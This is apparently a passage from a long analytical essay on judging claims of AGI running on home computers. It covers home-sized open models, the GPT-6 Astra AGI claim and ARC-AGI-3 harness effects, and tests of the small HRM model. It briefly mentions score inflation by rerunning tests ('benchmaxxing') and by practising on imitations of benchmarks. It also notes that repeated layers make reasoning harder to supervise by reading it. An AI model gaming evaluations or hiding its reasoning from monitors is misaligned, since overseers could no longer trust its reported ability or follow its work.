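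The best models are much further ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by 9 June 2026, two months before the home-sized Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%. The best models must have passed 42.4% before that date, so Qwen3.8-27B was more than two months behind, and probably much more.

Two more home-sized models have come out since. Thinking Machines, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released one on 20 November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says the model needs about 20 GB of memory. The company's researchers took it on a flight, where it ran on a laptop without an internet connection and built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

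Alibaba followed on 4 December with Qwen4-35B-A3B. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that the model scores higher on the current Intelligence Index than any other with fewer than 150 billion parameters.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Parameters used per token | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Intelligence Index (current version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% | 20 |
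| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion, some of them repeatedly | 84.5% | 49.3% | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion, plus 22 billion in add-on modules | 3 billion | not listed | not listed | 25 |

Both newer models are mixtures of experts. Much of each model is divided into small blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In each expert layer, Qwen4-35B-A3B uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that is always active. The computer still has to store them all, but it reads only about a tenth of the 35 billion parameters for each token. 智东西 reports that one user got 123 tokens per second from a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. With a second card, the speed was still 85 tokens per second at a context of 200,000 tokens. A version compressed to three bits per parameter runs in 18 GB of memory, with another 20 GB on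 disk.

智东西 also tried the new model on a popular informal test, asking it for a three-dimensional animation of a pelican riding a bicycle. The background had some depth, but the pelican and bicycle looked flat. In Alibaba's own tests, the new model scored 16.1 on a demanding programming benchmark, compared with 27.1 for a larger Alibaba model, but it beat the larger model on six other tests.

None of these results comes close to establishing general intelligence. ARC Prize lists no scores for the home-sized models on ARC-AGI-3, its newest test, which uses unfamiliar games. Inkling 2 Small, a larger model in the same family as Inkling 2 Mini, scored 2.55%, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 97% and 100% in October and November. A claimed home AGI that did well on new games like these would immediately stand out from anything people can download and run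 on one graphics card.

### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. Its researchers limited model size to what would fit on a card at four bits per parameter, which they put at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later 32 GB RTX 5090. They fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models below the limit at each date and another to the scores of the frontier models, then measured the average time between the two lines.

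The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index of the time, and a little over 7 months on the knowledge and reasoning exams GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since votes on people's own questions are harder to prepare for than a fixed exam, but it could have other causes. The estimate may also be a little short because Epoch AI chose models that would fit at four bits but took their scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports, which usually test models at higher precision. The compressed copy on a home computer may do slightly worse.

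On the other hand, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, and people willing to wait longer can run larger ones. Home-sized models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

No later study repeats the whole calculation, but one comparison from 2026 had a similar result. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an Artificial Analysis report of 14 April, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about eight months earlier, in August 2025. Medium is not GPT-5's best setting, so the lag behind the full model was longer.

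The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those a home computer can run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Now that companies build models mainly to work as agents, open models have passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after 6 months. These open models need data-centre hardware or something near it, so a home user has to wait until somebody gets the same ability into a smaller model.

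Cloutier and colleagues had doubts about their own measure. The open model Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training on exercises that closely imitate public benchmarks. Counting from release dates also leaves out the time between finishing a model and releasing it, which was 218 days for GPT-4.

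The lag helps in judging a claim of AGI at home. If a home system seems about as good as the frontier models of early 2026, it was probably made by compressing existing models, even if its owner credits a new algorithm. A system that beats today's frontier models on tests nobody could have prepared for would be much harder to explain that way. An average across general benchmarks can't show how soon a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, will reach home computers.

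### What makes models smaller

A 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 is much better than one of the same size from 2024, mainly because of better training and learning from larger models. Quantisation makes the file smaller but doesn't explain the improvement.

Alibaba's models of a given size have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters outperformed a predecessor with 235 billion. The Decoder credits a better design, better data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Alibaba Cloud reports that the next version, with 27 billion parameters, beat the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter model on every major programming benchmark it used. Some of the wins were narrow, such as 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified,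 a set of real software faults to repair.

*The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Prices fell fastest at the highest level of performance the researchers examined, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 at the lowest. The researchers suggest that distillation and mixtures of experts may account for some of this difference.

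Distillation helps because ordinary text seldom shows how a person reached an answer. A strong model can write out full solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems. The developer discards the ones with wrong answers and trains the small model on the rest. The small model gets a worked example for each kind of problem, so it doesn't have to discover the method by trial and error. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. Four months later, a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 model scored 62% without needing more memory.

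The teacher model may belong to a different company. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final training phase of Thinking Machines' first Inkling model used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Inkling 2 Mini uses two further methods. Thinking Machines trained most of its parameters in a four-bit format from the start, so rounding them afterwards loses less. The model also runs its middle layers three times for each token, which gives more computation from the same parameters. This repetition makes the model harder to supervise by reading its reasoning, because it does more of the work without writing it down. Thinking Machines tested how long a task a research version could do without any written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The length rose from 16 seconds with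 one pass to 37 seconds with three. The written reasoning got shorter but remained readable.

More passes did not improve the model's recall of facts. Thinking Machines found that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters, and Inkling 2 Mini compensates by searching the web. This is relevant to Byrnes's estimate that about 10 GB might hold everything a person knows. Current small models can reason well for their size, but those running on a single card have not matched a large model's knowledge. An examiner can therefore test a system that supposedly runs entirely at home by disconnecting it from the internet and asking about obscure facts. A compressed model should do noticeably worse than a frontier model, while a system that secretly uses a data centre will stop working.

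### "Runs on" can mean almost anything

A home computer can also run a model far too large for its memory, though very slowly. In July 2026, *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on Colibrì, a program that runs GLM-5.2 with 25 GB of ordinary memory and doesn't need a large graphics card. The 1.5 terabytes in the headline is the size of the model's 744 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

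Colibrì's developer explained the method in a forum post, *Show HN*. Quantisation to four bits reduces the model to about 380 GB. GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, and the parts that it needs for every token take up only 9.9 GB, so Colibrì keeps them in memory. The 21,504 experts stay on disk, at about 19 MB each. For each token, the program fetches the ones it needs, which are eight in each of 75 layers:

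75 × 8 × 19 MB ≈ 11.4 GB per token

The technology site KOCPC reports that the developer's disk runs at about 1 GB per second. At that speed, each token takes more than 11 seconds, and the measured speed just after starting was 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. The program speeds up once the most frequently used experts are in memory.

At the starting speed, a 1,000-token reply would take between three and six hours. A 110,000-token task, like the average one that Qwen3.8-27B did for Artificial Analysis, would take two to four weeks. The developer was open about this and said that speed wasn't the point, but someone else could truthfully describe the same setup as "a frontier-level model running on a home PC". A claim of AGI at home therefore has to include a speed, and the time to finish a real task is more informative than tokens per second.

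### One copy or ten thousand

Speed is only part of what a data centre adds. It can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours:

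10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 100 years

A single agent on a home computer would need about a century to do the same amount of work, even if it ran as fast as each of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's model was also much stronger than any model that fits on a gaming graphics card. A weaker model might never find the solution, however long it ran, because it might be unable to take one of the necessary steps.

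The figure of a century is rough even as a measure of work. Ten thousand agents are bound to repeat some of each other's mistakes, which one agent with good notes might avoid. A gaming card can also run more than one session at once, because it spends most of its time reading parameters and can use each one for several sessions before reading the next. Each session needs its own cache, though, and by Epoch AI's figures, a 32 GB card has room for the model and two caches. Running two sessions would reduce the century to perhaps fifty years. Models with smaller caches could run more sessions and take less time.

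How much this limits the danger depends on the kind of harm. A project that requires an enormous search, such as a major scientific discovery, is beyond one home computer for now. But one copy of the AI is enough for a fraud or a break-in that would take one competent person a few days. Byrnes's argument that some disasters need only a certain level of ability applies here, provided that ability includes finishing the work in a reasonable time.

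The limit also won't last if the computation needed for a given task keeps falling threefold each year. In four years it would fall 81-fold, so work that now takes a century on this machine would take about 15 months. That assumes the trend holds for frontier research, which nobody has shown.

Someone who controlled many home computers would not have to wait. Ten thousand RTX 4090s is less than 8% of the number Nvidia had reportedly sold by early 2023. Using them all for one project would require many willing owners or many hacked machines, so in this case the danger depends more on access to other people's computers than on how little hardware each copy needs.

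### Should people run models at home?

People have ordinary reasons to want a model on their own computer. Their files and questions stay private, and the model works without an internet connection. No company can withdraw it, raise its price or change how it behaves. The owner can also train it further for a special purpose. This independence also means no company can notice or stop a harmful use.

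Sam Altman has a different argument against local models, based on the shortage of memory chips. On a podcast in October, he called it "quite terrible" for everyone to have some of the world's limited supply sitting in their own computer. When memory is this scarce, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud" (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*).

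Altman's argument is hard to dispute as a point about efficiency. A home card is idle while its owner sleeps or watches television. A data centre can keep its chips busy all day and produce a token for each of many customers every time it reads the parameters. Tangermann calls the argument tone-deaf, because the AI companies' own demand has helped to make memory so expensive for everyone else. Altman also runs a company that sells access to models in the cloud. His argument gives no weight to privacy or independence, and many people would gladly accept some wasted memory to have them.

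The shortage may slow the spread of home AI more than Altman's opinion does. Tangermann describes memory and storage as practically unaffordable, and a slump in the PC market. But this mostly affects people who still have to buy a computer. Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a six-year-old gaming card, and someone who already has one only needs to download the model.

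## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The most prominent claim of AGI so far is about a model that runs only in data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips and released it on 3 September 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI, and the head of Nvidia said AGI had arrived. Outside experts began testing the model immediately, with far better resources than anyone would have for checking an unknown inventor's computer. Their results show how much even a good test can establish.

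### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea connected with the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

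Brockman came closest to defining AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. For him, the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs. It could do this by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself. But he didn't say how much learning was required or how to measure it, and he was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would qualify.

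Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. The Next Web (2026) reported that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training and 400,000 more to come. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had suggested to Huang that the test for AGI could be whether an AI can build a company worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI by this measure already existed, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune (2026) quotes the exchange). On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that his September post did not mention Fridman's test. Huang could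 still be right, but he profits when people believe the claim, and he gave no evidence that others could check.

A week after the release the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence. Outsiders therefore had to choose their own test, and most of the argument was about one called ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on it.

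### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI-3 is based on a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough hand-written rules or enough practice, a developer can produce an excellent chess program that can't do anything else. Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. If one player masters an unfamiliar card game after 20 rounds and another needs 20 million, the first is more intelligent by that measure, even if they end up playing equally well.

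Simplified, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

for tasks at which the system reaches a set level of skill. The difficulty of generalising is how much the new situations differ from what the system has already met. Chollet defined these quantities through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so a practical test can only approximate the measure.

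His approximation was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so general knowledge gives little advantage. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on it. GPT-6 scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

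ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player, a person or an AI, sees a grid and a few available actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. In one game, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must discover that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. Later levels add new rules. The player therefore has to explore, form a theory of the game, guess the goal and make a plan. The number of actions taken is used to measure how much experience the player needed.

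### How people did

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline, the median for people who finished that level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions with one attempt at each game. Participants got the same information as an AI player and weren't told that the games were also a test for AI.

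ARC Prize first used the second-best person's performance on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median after finding that the original baseline gave luck too much influence, since one unlucky early move could spoil a level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient performance on one level can make up for a poor one on another. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. A score of 100% now means that the AI finished every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished it.

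ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", but this means only that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 games it has made public, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game won it, while only two of 14 people won one of the hardest. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, so a perfect score is a stricter requirement for ability "about as good as a competent adult" than ARC Prize's description suggests.

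### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%, but scores improved within months. Chollet had said at the launch that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and Semafor had suggested that the test could give early warning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | Standard |
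| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% | Not stated |

ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games to find out why the spring models did so badly. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In the painting game, Opus had discovered both the rotation and the dipping by its sixth move, but never combined them to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball. Sometimes a model won a level by accident. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, and the same theory left it stuck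 on the second level.

These games also show that the score depends on more than the share of levels completed. Opus got 2.04% for the game in which it finished one level of seven, and 0.15% for another in which it finished one of eight. A model gains almost nothing when it starts to finish levels slowly, but a great deal once it finishes them all quickly. The climb from under 1% to nearly 100% therefore makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. Still, going from failure at most games to success at all of them in about six months is a large improvement. The later models cannot have known the answers, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for these scores.

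### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. The model chooses which notes to keep as it plays, and the harness passes them to its next turn. Any reasoning not in those notes is lost. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI offers its customers to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress the history when it gets too long.

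The adapter made much more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning set to its maximum, and 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". On games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. In the standard harness, it probably had to keep working out things it had already understood.

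The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI is selling a model. The headline goes too far because, according to ARC Prize, the adapter only preserves and compresses Astra's own work, so Astra still had to solve the games. People in the tests also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter result is arguably the fairer comparison with them, though the standard result is fairer for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, since that harness provides all the information needed.

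The Next Web's criticism is right about the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which also appeared in its own coverage. The lower figure came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Without an adapter score for GPT-5.6, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it. Nvidia had built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, a July model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. This isn't the same as scoring 100%, because clearing a level can take any number of actions, but it suggests that better harnesses produced part of the September jump.

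The November scores probably have the same complication. ARC Prize's results list doesn't name the harness used for any model, but GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% is close to its adapter result and far from its standard one.

Anyone testing a supposed AGI on a home computer should expect effects of this size. An inventor will naturally demonstrate the system in the harness that suits it best, and that harness may do much more than preserve notes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize counts this as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and the people it tested had no similar tools. An examiner could run the home system first in a plain harness and then in the inventor's, and read the code of the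 inventor's harness to see what it adds.

### Fewer moves than a person

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that could win the games would explore far more than a person.

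ARC Prize also singled out Astra's notes for their precision. For each game, the model invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. Huxiu objects that Astra discards the notation after each game, so nothing it learns carries over to the next. A person who played all 135 games would presumably get better at them. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from one level to the next within a game, but its scores don't show whether a system gets better over weeks of varied work, as a new employee would have to.

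Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost $18,817 and covered at most 110 games (135 in total, minus the 25 public ones), an average of at least $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win. It also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. OpenAI's price includes profit and much else, so it doesn't measure the computation needed. Still, it shows that matching people in the number of moves is little evidence of whether a system is cheap enough to run at home.

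Astra's weaker runs often cost more. In the standard harness with no reasoning, it scored 35.2% at a cost of $49,791. A player that has not understood the rules keeps making attempts, and the company charges for each one.

By Chollet's own argument, the action count is also incomplete, because it covers the experience Astra gained during a game but not what it learned in training. A developer can make thousands of imitations of the public games and let an AI practise on them. The AI might then need few moves in a new game because it had already met most of the ideas in it. Its skill would then come from prior practice, as Chollet warned. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's design. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained about this lack of information on the day of the release. A home inventor could remove this doubt about their own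 system by letting examiners inspect its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can remove it for Astra.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra's result a major milestone and a "step-function change", but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real work often has none of these features. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open that Astra might be.

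Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar point in comments to the magazine Information Age. He described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and said that it leaves out much of human intelligence. He thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

Results on other tests support this caution. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its then-current Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to The Next Web, Astra gave far fewer false answers on a knowledge test and did better at long professional tasks. It did worse than its predecessor on a test weighted by economic value, on banking support and on reasoning about long documents. If Astra had achieved generality, it should have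 scored higher than its predecessor on a broad index, unless the predecessor was already general or the index measured the wrong things.

OpenAI also changed its own figures after publication. Fortune compared saved copies of the launch page and found five altered results. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, when the model and the harness are still changing, and suggested that companies state what changed. ARC Prize's result is more trustworthy than most of the launch figures because an outside organisation ran the test and published every setting it tried.

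### How Astra compares with older tests

People proposed tests for human-level AI long before ARC. The AGI Society compared Astra's results with many of them and found that much of the evidence it needed came from other systems or didn't exist.

The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models but gives no result for Astra. Few people doubt that current models can pass some version of the game, but a pass is weak evidence of general ability. In 2014, a simple chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled some judges by posing as a teenager writing in a foreign language, which excused its mistakes.

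Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra has no body, so it could take the test only by controlling a robot. The main results the society lists for Astra are all for work at a computer. A desktop AGI would also lack a body, but that would count as a failure only under a definition of AGI that includes physical work.

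The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. A human-level system should be able to do the jobs that people do for pay, and its progress is measured by the share of those jobs it can do acceptably. No score on a set of separate tasks can settle whether a system passes, because a job also involves noticing what needs doing and being reliable for months. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Few employers would keep someone who failed one in five tasks of that length. Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco, run by an AI alone, that fell behind on the rent, approved leave without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in four months.

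The most demanding test comes from a bet. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet at odds of ten to one on whether AI could do them by the end of 2027. Brundage took the optimistic side. The tasks include following a film and laughing in the right places, mastering a new video game within hours, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. They regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

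On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra has since come close to at least one of them, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI used Astra to do this for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but the task calls for arbitrary proofs, so one success doesn't complete it. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, but its games are much simpler than commercial games.

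A stronger internal model found the proof in the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra only checked it. OpenAI published the solution within days of the AGI claims, and many people naturally took it as support for them. The AGI Society's most useful point was that one system's discovery and another system's score on a game do not show that a single system can do both. Failures, too, count only against the system that made them. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had to supervise an AI for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That AI was GPT-5.6, so the story is not evidence against Astra.

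The owner of a home computer could make this mistake with a folder of specialised models, one for programming, one for pictures and one for mathematics. If a program chooses between them without help, an examiner can fairly test the collection as one system. It would still have to pass every test in the same configuration and handle tasks that need several abilities at once.

### Who is moving the standard?

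Marcus called Astra a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. His main question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and to have many problems with open-ended work.

He had made the wider argument earlier, with two colleagues, in reply to a *Nature* essay saying AI had already reached human-level intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that "AGI" originally meant flexible ability in a wide range of situations, and that people who claim AGI have replaced this with high scores on particular tests. Developers can train for a test, and a model that does well on it may fail when conditions change slightly.

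They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. When people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident. Their confidence would therefore differ in the cases where a mistake is likely. This difference doesn't show that a model must work like a person to be general. If a system also learned when to be unsure, even in situations nobody had prepared it for, the difference in process would be a much weaker objection to calling it general.

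Part of their case is weaker now. They wrote that AI's mathematical results mostly came from quickly searching and recombining known methods, and that some of the problems it solved were more obscure than difficult. That isn't true of Navier–Stokes. Their point about reliability in everyday work has held up better.

The usual reply is that critics raise the standard whenever AI reaches it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Marcus. It says he helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult's abilities, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. A reader of the original bet also objected that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

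The accusation that Marcus invented the ten tasks in response to Astra is unfair, because the bet is from 2024 and the definition came out in 2025. But the objection that the tasks are too hard is a good one. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, but failure would show very little, because almost every human would fail too. A home system could be about as capable as a competent adult without being able to win a Nobel Prize.

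ARC Prize is open to a similar complaint, since it has introduced a harder test each time models mastered the last one and is planning another, perhaps about open-ended innovation. It has kept the same definition, and it announced the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before any model did well on that test. But the definition covers every skill a person can acquire, so ARC Prize can always find something it hasn't tested yet. If people can keep designing tests that ordinary adults pass and the best AI fails, there is a real gap between AI and humans. Walsh is confident that people will easily find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Once only exceptional people can pass the new tests, the tests no longer measure that gap.

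The people making the claims have also changed the standard, and Huang did so within six months. Experts who use different definitions can keep arguing whatever a system does, so their disagreement does not show that Astra falls short of AGI, contrary to Huxiu's argument. To avoid these problems with a home system, the inventor and the examiners would have to agree on the tests, the harness, the comparison group and the passing score before the system receives any of the questions.

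### What the word changed

Shortly before Brockman's briefing, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. He was right about the legal significance. Clauses in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once depended on the term, but according to Huxiu, fixed dates have replaced them.

Financial markets hardly reacted either. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. Halperin told Roytburg that inflation-adjusted interest rates are a better sign than share prices. If investors expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, those rates should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth, but Astra's release barely affected them. The market reaction is evidence of the economic effect investors expect from the technology, which depends on how fast businesses adopt it as well as on how general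 it is.

OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking ability, regardless of whether it was AGI. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model at this level can potentially find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could decide this while its president was still calling AGI a fuzzy thing, because a particular dangerous ability is much easier to test for than general intelligence.

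## Small reasoning models whose claims were tested

The closest real case to a stranger claiming to have AGI on a desktop is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published with its code in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, a thousandth as many as Qwen3.8-27B. At 16 bits each, they fit in 54 megabytes, which any home computer can hold. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented it as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems", though they did not call it AGI. Posts about the model on X drew more than 4 million views.

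HRM solves grid puzzles. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, with no text. It scored 40.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It also found the shortest path through most of a set of large mazes, while the language models solved none.

Wang and colleagues credited a brain-inspired design. One part of the network is meant for fast, detailed work. Another part, meant for slow, abstract planning, updates only after the first has taken several steps.

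HRM solved 55% of Sudoku puzzles when trained on 1,000 examples, and its nearly perfect results came from training on 3.8 million. The paper's summary is easy to misread because it mentions the 1,000 examples and the nearly perfect results together.

### Where HRM's score came from

ARC Prize ran HRM's code on its hidden tasks, and the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the drop from the public score as normal, though on the high side. A model that had overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less, so the headline result was largely real. ARC Prize found 32% impressive for such a small model but did not consider 2% meaningful progress.

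The testers then changed one part of the system at a time:

- They replaced the brain-inspired network with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The score came within about 5 points of HRM's, although the transformer did less computation and nobody had tuned it.
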